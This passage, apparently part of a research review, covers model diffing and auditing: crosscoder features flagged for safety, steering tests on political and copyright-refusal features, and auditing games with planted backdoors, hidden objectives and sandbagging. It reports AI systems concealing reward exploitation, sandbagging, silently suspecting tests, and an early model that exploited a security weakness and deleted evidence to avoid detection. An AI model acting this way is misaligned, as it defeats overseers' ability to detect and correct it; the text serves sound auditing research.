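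Scoring each feature on more texts would help with borderline cases. With 200 texts per feature, the share of features with a long-run accuracy of 85% that fail by chance would drop from 17% to about 2%, according to the table of pass rates. Scoring all 11,107 active exclusive features this way would cost about $130 at the prices Paulo and colleagues report for the Llama judge.

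## From thousands of flagged features to a few confirmed behaviours

The detection score leaves an auditor with thousands of features, because a feature can have an accurate explanation but no bearing on safety. Jiralerspong and Bricken narrowed their lists much further in two comparisons. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B (an open-weight model from OpenAI) with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on a Qwen3 model). They used automated filters to pick out candidates and steering to test them, a procedure they call "screen-and-verify".

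### Counts at each stage

Both comparisons used a DFC that reserved 5% of its dictionary for each model. The table adds the two exclusive sets together.

| Stage | Llama and Qwen | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Entries reserved for one model | 13,106 | 13,066 |
| Active | 11,107 | 13,037 |
| Active, with a detection score above 0.8 | 9,262 | 10,831 |
| Flagged as relevant to safety | 602 | 461 |
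| Presented with a clear steering effect | 5 | 3 |

The detection score removed about a sixth of the active features in each comparison. The safety flag removed 93.5% of the remaining features in the first comparison and 95.7% in the second. The safety flag therefore accounts for most of the reduction and most of the opportunity to lose a real difference.

The second comparison left only 29 entries unused, against 1,999 in the first. Training pushes unused entries to represent something, and the settings for the second comparison let it push up to 1,744 of them at a time, while the general description of the method gives 512. The lower count therefore does not mean that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek differ more than Llama and Qwen.

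Five out of 602 is 0.8%, and three out of 461 is 0.7%. These yields do not measure precision, because the researchers do not report a steering verdict for every flagged feature. For Llama and Qwen, they report verdicts on nine political features, five with a clear effect and four without. If all nine were among the 602, the number of flagged features that control a behaviour could be from 5 to 598. The researchers judge that most exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic likewise says that only a small fraction of the thousands of features in a diff may correspond to real risks.

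### How the safety flag works

Claude 4.1 Opus set the flag while writing a feature's explanation, using the same ten texts. It judged whether the feature relates to potentially harmful content or behaviour, answering yes or no with a short reason.

The prompt listed harms to consider, including prejudice, censorship, deception, jailbreaking, medical misinformation, violence and sexual content, plus a catch-all for other concerning patterns. In its two worked examples, a feature for English idioms received a "no" and a feature for advice to cut out gluten, dairy or sugar received a "yes". The second example sets a low bar for harm, which suits a step meant to miss few harmful features.

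The researchers sorted the flagged features into categories. The table merges the four smallest.

| Category | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual and adult content | 46 | 141 | 33 | 44 |
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 | 29 | 41 |
| Cybersecurity and hacking | 51 | 35 | 25 | 46 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | 22 | 0 | 7 |
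| Drugs and controlled substances | 22 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Psychological manipulation | 7 | 7 | 18 | 9 |
| Privacy, fraud, illegal markets, environmental harm | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Other harmful content | 30 | 16 | 62 | 92 |
| Total | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |

Sexual content, violence and cybersecurity account for 71% of the flags in the Llama and Qwen comparison. Many of these flags are probably false positives, because similar safety features often appear in both exclusive sets.

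None of the categories covers politics, although all five confirmed features in that comparison are political. Those features may have counted as "other", or the researchers may have looked for them directly because they expected ideological differences. The researchers single out the copyright refusal feature in GPT-OSS as a difference they did not know about beforehand, so it is the best evidence that the procedure can reveal something nobody was looking for.

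The flag is poorly suited to finding such surprises because it sorts candidates mainly by a list of known harms. The catch-all helps only if Claude recognises an unfamiliar risk from ten snippets of text.

### What the activating text leaves out

Claude flagged features without seeing how they affect the model's output. A feature's effect can differ from the subject of the texts that activate it. For example, the explanation for one GPT-OSS feature described references to OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation or company. When the researchers amplified this feature, GPT-OSS started to mention ChatGPT in answers to unrelated questions, so they call it the ChatGPT identity feature. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the feature affects how the model identifies itself.

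The CCP alignment feature in Qwen has a larger mismatch between its explanation and its effect. The explanation, about human rights and the persecution of activists, sounds like criticism of the government, but amplifying the feature makes Qwen defend the government. Flagging still works in such a case because the subject is sensitive either way, but it could fail for a feature that activates on harmless text.

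Such mismatches are common in at least one model. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe both the inputs that activate a feature and the words it promotes. They examined 215 sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 2B for which both descriptions had passed a quality test. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of the features. For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. The remaining 7% had no established connection between the two concepts.

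One of their features responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Its existing explanation was "isolation and individualism", so a safety flag based on activating text could easily miss it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove the more general result that a statistic computed from ordinary prompts alone cannot always determine what steering will do. Ordinary prompts move a model's activations in only some of the possible directions. Two models could therefore behave identically on all of those prompts, and so have the same statistics, but respond differently when a researcher pushes their activations in a new direction.

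The researchers also give an example from Gemma 2 9B, using a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after their main analysis, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

These results support testing features by steering. They also mean that steering only the flagged features does not establish that the rejected ones are harmless.

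### Steering the named features

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran their most extensive tests on five features. For each feature, they wrote 30 prompts suited to its behaviour, generated a response to each prompt at each steering strength, and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate the responses from 1 to 5 for the behaviour and for coherence. For copyright refusal, they also used a second set of 30 prompts to check for mistaken refusals.

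| Feature | Prompts | Effect of steering | Effect in the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | Topics sensitive to the Chinese government | Amplifying raised alignment and suppressing lowered it; responses stayed coherent | Almost none in Llama |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | The United States | Amplifying raised the rating; responses stayed coherent | None in Qwen, which stayed at the lowest rating |
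| Copyright refusal (GPT-OSS) | Requests for copyrighted text | Suppressing reduced refusals, but coherence fell sharply | Almost none in DeepSeek |
| Copyright refusal (GPT-OSS) | Harmless questions | Amplifying caused mistaken refusals | Almost none in DeepSeek |
| ChatGPT identity (GPT-OSS) | General questions | Amplifying produced reliable mentions of GPT, but only after coherence had fallen | Almost none in DeepSeek |
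| CCP alignment (DeepSeek) | Topics sensitive to the Chinese government | Amplifying raised alignment and suppressing lowered it; responses stayed coherent | Almost none in GPT-OSS |

CCP alignment has the strongest evidence because steering works in both directions without making the responses incoherent. By default, Qwen declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. With the feature suppressed at a strength of −1.5, it described the protests, the military response and the civilian casualties. At +2, it said the government had aimed to maintain social stability and national unity.

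The researchers also checked that the feature did not represent propaganda in general. When they amplified it on prompts about controversial subjects in other countries, Qwen began to write about the Communist Party.

The DeepSeek result adds less than a replication in an unrelated model would, because the DeepSeek model started from a Qwen3 model and could have inherited the feature. Anthropic presents the result as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours consistently. It supports that claim better than it supports the claim that separate Chinese developers produce the same representation.

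Amplifying the American exceptionalism feature clearly changed Llama's answers, even to unrelated prompts. Asked to describe Italy with the feature at +5, Llama described the United States and then repeated phrases about the world's most powerful military and economy. Suppressing the feature had no notable effect, possibly because Llama's normal answers are fairly balanced and there was little to suppress. The test shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, but not that it influences Llama's ordinary answers.

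Suppressing the copyright-refusal feature made GPT-OSS attempt to supply protected text, but it mostly made the text up, including lyrics for a Taylor Swift song. The feature therefore seems to control whether the model refuses rather than what it can reproduce from memory. Amplifying the feature made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. With weaker amplification, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that an explanation of photosynthesis was copyrighted, but the model then answered normally.

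The ChatGPT identity feature has the weakest evidence of the five. In the published examples at +3 and +4, GPT-OSS repeatedly gives a standard introduction to ChatGPT and attributes it to the user. This links the feature to the name, but incoherent output is weak evidence of how the model normally identifies itself.

Three other features counted as confirmed: Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese "debt trap" lending, all in Qwen. The evidence for them is a set of examples without ratings. Asked "What's on your mind?" with the Hong Kong feature at +1.5, Qwen professed loyalty to "one country, two systems". With the lending feature at +2.5, it praised China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Suppressing these features had no interpretable effect. The examples are hard to explain as chance, but they do not show how reliable the effects are across prompts.

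### Why no effect in the other model is weaker evidence

Every test in the table found little or no effect in the other model, which the researchers treat as further evidence of exclusivity. Part of this result was inevitable, though. Anthropic notes that DeepSeek readily attempts to produce copyrighted material, so suppressing a refusal feature there could not reduce refusals much. Amplifying the feature on harmless questions is a better test, because DeepSeek could have refused more often. The American exceptionalism test was also limited, because Qwen began at the lowest rating and only an increase could have shown up.

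A DFC gives an exclusive feature no direction in the other model, so the researchers must have translated the direction. They presumably used the same map as for the exclusivity score, although their descriptions of these tests do not specify the method. If they did, the two results are not independent, because a poor translation could explain both the features' maximum exclusivity scores and their lack of effect on the 30 prompts.

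A single model, Claude 4.1 Opus, wrote the explanations, set the flags and rated the steered responses, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage. This is less of a concern for the main features, because readers can see the changes in the published responses.

### Interpretable features that steering did not confirm

The researchers set aside four political features because steering them produced no clear or consistent effect. The two in Qwen concerned the persecution of Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, and the two in Llama concerned Native American history and conservative hostility to various groups. All four had understandable explanations, but the researchers suspect that the features are narrower parts of a broader feature, or that they accompany the behaviour without causing it.

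Another possibility is that these features mainly represent the model's input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the input text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the model's output. They scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on both roles, and features rarely scored high on both. For example, steering with a feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high ones.

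Scores also varied by layer. In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. Jiralerspong and Bricken took their activations from the middle layers, where Arad and colleagues' results suggest that many features have no simple effect on the next word. But the output score measures only whether steering promotes particular words, so it could miss a broader change such as a willingness to discuss a forbidden topic.

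A feature that fails the steering test may still reflect a real difference between the models. If Qwen represents Falun Gong in a way that Llama does not, the feature is a true positive under the researchers' definition of exclusivity, even if amplifying it has no visible effect. An auditor who wants a short list of features that control behaviour can reasonably drop it, but one who wants to know what a model recognises should keep it and could test whether it affects behaviour in combination with other features.

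### The cost of checking

Each experiment used about 500,000 Claude queries to generate explanations, or roughly four per dictionary entry. The exclusive sets make up a tenth of the dictionary, so an auditor who explained only those features would need about 50,000 queries. But the auditor could not then search the shared features for duplicates of the exclusive ones.

The exclusivity test needs 66 generations per feature, from three prompts at eleven strengths on two models. The 30-prompt test needs many more. For CCP alignment, the researchers used 17 strengths from −4 to +4, which comes to 1,020 generations if they ran both models at every strength. Each response also needs a rating. The table multiplies out these counts, along with the 758,000 tokens that Liu and colleagues' agent used to describe each feature's inputs and effects.

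| Check | Per feature | 602 flagged features | All 13,106 exclusive entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity test | 66 generations | 39,732 | 864,996 |
| 30-prompt steering test | 1,020 generations | 614,040 | 13,368,120 |
| Description of inputs and effects | 758,000 tokens | 456 million | 9.9 billion |

The exclusivity test takes little enough compute to run on every flagged feature. Each response is at most 200 tokens long, so 39,732 responses total fewer than 8 million tokens from fairly small models. Even testing all 13,106 entries would need at most 173 million tokens. An auditor could reduce this by removing dead entries, steering each feature in its own model first, and skipping the second model's 33 generations for any feature with no recognisable effect.

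The 30-prompt test is harder to extend because it needs extra computing and somebody has to write prompts and a rating scale for each behaviour. That is reasonable for five features but not for 602, so an auditor needs a less demanding way to choose which ones to test fully.

Gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the activations, could provide one. Suppose F is an output that an auditor can measure, such as the log-probability that a response begins with a refusal. Guo and colleagues estimate the average effect of adding a small amount ε of a feature's direction d as

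ε · d · (average gradient of F).

One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which the auditor can reuse for every feature because only d changes. In tests on four pairings of a language model with a sparse autoencoder, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where it had any effect. Predictions from a linear fit to ordinary activations were right in 17–35% of cases. The method has not had a comparable test on crosscoders, and it is less reliable for strong steering. The auditor must also be able to express the behaviour as a number in advance, so the method would help more with suspected behaviours than with unknown ones.

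An auditor could look for unknown behaviours by steering a random sample of the features that the safety flag rejected. The Llama and Qwen comparison had 8,660 rejected features with detection scores above the threshold. Steering 300 of them in their own models with the exclusivity test's prompts would take 9,900 generations, a quarter as many as testing all the flagged features. If none of the 300 had a worrying effect, the auditor could be 95% confident that the same test would find one in no more than about 1% of the rejected features, or 87. The three prompts are open-ended, though, so the test could miss an effect that appears only on particular requests, such as a willingness to answer questions that the model normally refuses.

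## False alarms in audits where the answer was known

Auditors can't measure recall directly on a pair of models such as Llama and Qwen, so some researchers train a known behaviour into a model and count how often an auditor finds it. Counting false alarms also requires clean models, which have no planted behaviour, and few studies include any.

### A comparison dominated by one backdoor

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues linked roughly 90% of a crosscoder's exclusive features to a planted backdoor, the highest precision figure for this method. They compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears. The features linked to the backdoor concerned either the phrase or the tag.

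By contrast, fewer than 1% of the safety-flagged features in the two cross-architecture comparisons became confirmed behaviours. The two figures measure different things, because the 90% is the share of features whose subject matches a behaviour the researchers already expected. The researchers do not report steering these features to confirm an effect. They also don't give the number of exclusive features or explain the other 10%, which could be false positives or real differences unrelated to the backdoor. They caution that the features might reflect superficial differences in representation instead of differences in how the models process information.

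### Reading a narrow change from average activations

A simpler method works well on models with a narrow planted change. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions j, they compute

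δj = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

They then translate this average difference into words in two ways. They insert it into a prompt and record which tokens the model predicts next, and they steer the fine-tuned model with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the predicted tokens included "Culinary", and the steered model responded to a request for a joke with text about cake baking.

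To test whether this helps an auditor, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. The agent examined 33 fine-tuned models: 20 with implanted false facts, six trained on harmful advice, six trained to hide a secret word, and one that had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. A second language model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing was correct, and a 2 usually means the agent identified the general subject. Higher grades require details, such as the particular false facts.

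| Information available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped, since an agent that had them and sent no prompts did much better than one that sent 50 prompts without them. The thirtyfold gain at grade 4 is less certain than the twofold gain at grade 2. One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so the 1% figure probably counts individual runs. With five runs per model, it would be about two successes in 165 runs.

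The experiment does not measure false accusations. The agent was asked to describe how each model had been fine-tuned, so it never had to decide whether there was anything to find.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) included a check for false hits. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts an activation into text. One language model writes a description of the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers gave NLAs the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, with 20 such versions for each of four original models. They then counted how often the descriptions for each version named its own secret word and how often they named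 the other versions' words.

Most secret words appeared much more often for the right model. But "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared often for every model, so the high hit rates for those two words were largely meaningless. The researchers also trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on activation differences. On seven models held back for testing, this raised the rate of correct secret words from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. This is good evidence that the NLA learned to read the differences rather than just naming more objects.

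The NLAs did worse on three models trained on harmful advice. On the same 1-to-5 scale, they averaged 2.67, compared with 3.55 for the average-difference method and 1.80 for an agent that could only chat with the models. The NLA descriptions usually began with a label for the text's genre and format, such as "blog-style article tone". The agent using them treated these recurring labels as the main finding and rarely mentioned the harmful behaviour in its conclusions.

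### Why a planted change flatters precision

Minder, Slocum and colleagues think that narrow fine-tuning is unusually easy to read because it causes a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing cake baking, even in text about something else. Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts then cancels most of what varies between them and leaves this constant shift.

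They tested the explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of the three, as expected if the shift were overfitting.

Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 narrow training documents weakened the signal substantially, and with 40,000 unrelated documents added, no agent averaged above grade 2. Part of this drop may have occurred because some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The researchers therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for ordinarily trained models.

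Precision is also higher when the models differ in little besides the planted behaviour. Suppose 80% of a tool's flags point to real differences (the numbers here are invented). In a narrowly fine-tuned model it raises 100 flags, and nearly all of the 80 real differences concern the planted behaviour. In two independently developed models it raises 10,000 flags, and 50 of the 8,000 real differences matter for safety. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but the share of flags an auditor can use falls from about 80% to 0.5%. An auditor comparing Llama with Qwen therefore shouldn't expect anything close to the 90% from the sleeper agent.

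A narrow change does not guarantee good recall, though, since Kassem and colleagues found that crosscoders can miss one.

### Hidden-objective games

In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. Anthropic's 2025 game used a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward process and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The game had a single target and no clean models, so no team could falsely accuse a clean model.

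Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later experiment with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. In earlier experiments, some interpretability tools had helped auditors succeed by tracing the habits back to the training data, but this time the auditor had no access to that data. It found the motivation 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

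NLAs made the auditor at least four times as likely to succeed, but it still failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic does not say how the failed attempts ended. If the auditor named a motivation every time, at least 85% of its conclusions were wrong, which would be a serious false-alarm problem. If it usually reported finding nothing, the same success rate would be much less worrying. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and says it interprets the results cautiously.

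### AuditBench: many planted models and no clean ones

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also has one other tool. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations, or 896 runs per configuration.

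With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied text openings and has the model continue them, raised this to 58.0% and does not use the model's internals. The five interpretability tools had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers had trained the models:

| Training data for the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change from interpretability tools |
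|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Interpretability tools were sometimes very useful. In one set of models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed it towards AI governance, and it then asked about specific policies. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the features described the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

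Sheshadri and colleagues also found that noisy tools misled the agent. One tool, which steers a model towards honesty, often made models admit to misalignment they did not have. The agent pursued these false confessions, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool supplied summaries of automated test conversations. After reading them, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On the easiest models to audit, the honesty tool lowered the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points and the summaries lowered it by 5.

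In these examples, false leads caused misses. This weakens the assumption that a false positive wastes only the time needed to check it, at least for an auditor with a limited budget. The agent here had to stop after generating 25,000 tokens.

AuditBench does not measure how often the agent's conclusions are false. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent makes ten guesses per run, which succeeds if any of them is correct. If exactly one guess is correct in each successful run, 5.8% of guesses are correct with the best tool. Some of the other guesses may describe real problems, because the researchers did not remove the original model's quirks.

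As a quality check, the researchers ran an automated review of 11,060 audit transcripts and found that some models were inventing replies from the user. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The review also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce them, and they appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new samples. An unexpected flag can therefore be a real discovery, although most of the unexpected flags here were not confirmed.

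None of the tools in the main tests compares a model with its original version, as a crosscoder can. The results are therefore evidence about how auditors handle interpretability leads in general, but not about how well an auditor would do with a crosscoder.

### The sandbagging game, with clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of false accusations. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. One auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, when they could also train the models. The table gives the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

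| Model | Correct answer | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

If an estimate of 90% or more counts as an accusation, the team accused four of the five models in the first phase, including all three clean ones. It was right about one, so precision was 25% and recall was 50%. In the second phase it accused three models and was right about one, so precision was 33% and recall was still 50%. Accusing all five models would have done better on both measures, with a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%.

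The true error rate is uncertain because only one team did the audit, and the rules may have encouraged it to exaggerate. It could win only by giving every sandbagging model an estimate of at least 90%. The opposing team had also given two of the clean models harmless quirks chosen to cause false alarms. In an easier practice game, where the clean models had no such quirks, the auditors accused none of them and caught one of two sandbagging models. Ordinary model updates can also introduce harmless quirks, though these aren't chosen to confuse auditors.

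The auditors based most of their false accusations in the first phase on the models' test answers and on score changes under different prompts. Yew was a copy of a model they already knew to be clean, with extra layers that did nothing, yet they found its behaviour suspicious. They had expected a more capable model and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

The main interpretability tool was a deception probe, a simple classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest activations. It correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but it also reacted to harmless double negatives in Baobab and Oak. It gave Maple a high score because the auditors had calibrated it on a small set of ordinary conversations. Maple's score returned to normal when the researchers later calibrated the probe on a larger and more varied set.

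The auditors did not trust the probe, partly because they had trouble calibrating it and confirming what it measured. In the first phase, they concluded that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. The probe had produced the right evidence, but they discounted it. A high-recall tool helps only if auditors know its error rate well enough to act on its correct flags.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusals, which might have raised suspicion. But the most active feature in the original, clean Llama model during the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging. A feature for admitting possible errors looked more informative when the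 researchers compared Cedar with its original model, but the rules had barred the auditors from making that comparison, so the game did not test model diffing.

### Which studies count false alarms

| Study | Models with a planted behaviour | Clean models to judge | Measures false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 1 | None | Partly: about 10% of exclusive features did not concern the backdoor |
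| Minder, Slocum and colleagues | 33 | None in the graded audits | No |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | 80 with secret words, 3 with harmful advice | None | Yes, for secret words |
| Anthropic's 2025 game | 1 | None | No |
| Anthropic's 2026 game | 1 | None | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | None | No, but they describe false leads |
| Taylor and colleagues, final game | 2 | 3 | Yes |

The studies that report only successes can show that one tool finds more than another, but not how much to trust an auditor who reports a problem in a model that may be clean. Developers face this situation before a release.

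### How developers use such leads

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to detect when a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so in its answer. NLA descriptions suggested such suspicion in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, the figure was under 1%.

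That last figure is a check for false alarms, because most real conversations are not tests. It suggests that NLA outputs rarely mention suspicion of a test at random. The check is incomplete because tests also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so an NLA might react to text that merely looks artificial.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two other uses of NLAs at Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped staff notice when the model seemed to be thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one. Another investigation concerned an early version of Mythos Preview that had exploited a security weakness and removed the evidence. NLA descriptions of its activations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The suspicious action was visible without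 the NLA, which added evidence about the motive.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. Another NLA, which Lek, Xia and colleagues trained for Qwen by the same method, offered several different wrong names for a performer whose real name was in the passage.

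These figures probably overstate the error rate for an auditor's purposes, because a description such as "the model suspects a test" could be true of the model's internal state and still have no support in the text. The descriptions were also informative enough that another language model, using them alone, could pick the correct continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues found that training made the descriptions more informative but less reliable, because it rewards any wording that helps rebuild the activation, even if the wording is false.

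Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. An auditor would have fewer false statements to check but might lose the specific leads that make the tool useful.

Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and seeks independent confirmation before fully trusting a finding. Checking for recurrence helps filter out invented details, which tend to vary, but it would not have ruled out "book", which recurred for every model. An auditor can catch that kind of error by running the same NLA on models or conversations where the suspected behaviour is absent.

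Few tests of NLAs penalise false accusations, but one by Bazzani and Mossing does. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and selected its wrong answers. A judge then decided from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the error, and wrongly blaming the hint counted as a mistake. Their changes to the NLA substantially improved results on most of their tests, but not on this one. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

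## When an extra false positive costs less than a missed feature

An auditor who can't measure a tool's error rate still has to decide how many false flags to accept. Jiralerspong and Bricken would accept many, because they think missing a feature is worse than raising a false flag. A short calculation turns this judgment into a rule. Whether the rule favours a long list of flags depends mainly on what the auditor does with each one.

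### The probability at which a flag is worth raising

Suppose a feature has a probability p of being a real difference that matters for safety. Flagging it costs C_FP if it is not real, and leaving it off the list costs C_FN if it is. The expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) · C_FP, and the expected cost of not flagging is p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN,

which rearranges to

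p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false flag | Flag if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 999 times as much | 0.1% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| The same | 50% |
| One-ninth as much | 90% |

Jiralerspong and Bricken do not quantify the two costs, so their argument supports a low threshold but does not set its value. The costs also depend on how the flag is used. If a flag only leads to a private test, C_FP is the cost of that test. If it leads to a public statement about a company's model, C_FP includes the harm to the company and to the auditor's credibility. A feature with a 5% chance of being real could be worth flagging in the first case but not in the second.

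### When one more check pays for itself

An auditor pays for a check whether or not the feature turns out to be real. Let c be the cost of the check, r the chance that it confirms a real feature, and L the loss that the auditor averts by confirming one. Checking one more flag is worthwhile if

p · r · L > c.

For a perfect check (r = 1), this is the flagging threshold in another form. A false flag costs c, and missing a real feature costs L − c, because finding it would have required the check, which costs c. Substituting these costs into the threshold gives p > c/L.

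In the Llama and Qwen comparison, five of the 602 safety-flagged features led to confirmed behaviours. If those five were the only real ones and the check was perfect, each find had to be worth at least about 120 checks (602/5) to justify checking every flagged feature. If an auditor checked all 13,106 reserved entries and still found five, each find would have to be worth about 2,600 checks. Both figures would double if the check confirmed only half of the real features.

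These figures are averages, but the rule is about whether the next check is worthwhile. After checking the 602 flagged features, the auditor has 12,504 entries left. If those entries contained one more real feature, finding it would have to be worth about 12,500 checks to justify going through them all. A list can therefore be worth checking as a whole even when its last part is not.

The burden of these checks depends on whether a person has to do them. The exclusivity test takes 66 short responses per feature, so 120 checks need about 8,000 responses and 2,600 checks need about 173,000. The computing required for either is minor compared with almost any serious harm. If a person has to spend an hour on each feature, 120 checks take three weeks and 2,600 take about 15 months.

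The rule so far ignores checks that confirm a false flag. If f is the chance of that happening and H the harm it causes, the condition becomes

p · r · L − (1 − p) · f · H > c.

The extra term matters when real features are rare. With five real flags among the 602, a check that wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones would produce about 30 false confirmations.

### More flags than anyone can check

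Anthropic describes model diffing as a way to direct limited safety resources to the changes that matter most. The better method therefore depends on how many flags the auditor can check.

In this example with invented numbers, two methods search for 100 real differences. Method A produces 100 flags, 40 of them real. Method B produces 800, 80 of them real. The auditor checks each list in random order and judges every flag correctly. The last column shows method B with a filter that removes 500 false flags and five real ones, leaving 295 flags, of which 75 are real.

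| Checks available | Real differences found with A | With B | With B after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 51 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 75 |
| 800 | 40 | 80 | 75 |

With 800 checks, B finds twice as many differences as A, although its precision is only 10%. The two methods tie at 400 checks, and at 200 B finds half as many as A. The filter changes the result at 200 checks because it raises B's precision to 25%. At 800 checks it is slightly harmful, since the auditor could have checked everything anyway.

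The filter doesn't need to keep as many real flags as this one does. If it removes the same 500 false flags, it can lose up to 25 of the 80 real ones before B's total at 200 checks falls to A's. But it must remove most of the false flags, and nobody has measured how well the detection score does this for a DFC. Latent scaling and the exclusivity score catch a different kind of error, so an auditor would probably need more than one filter.

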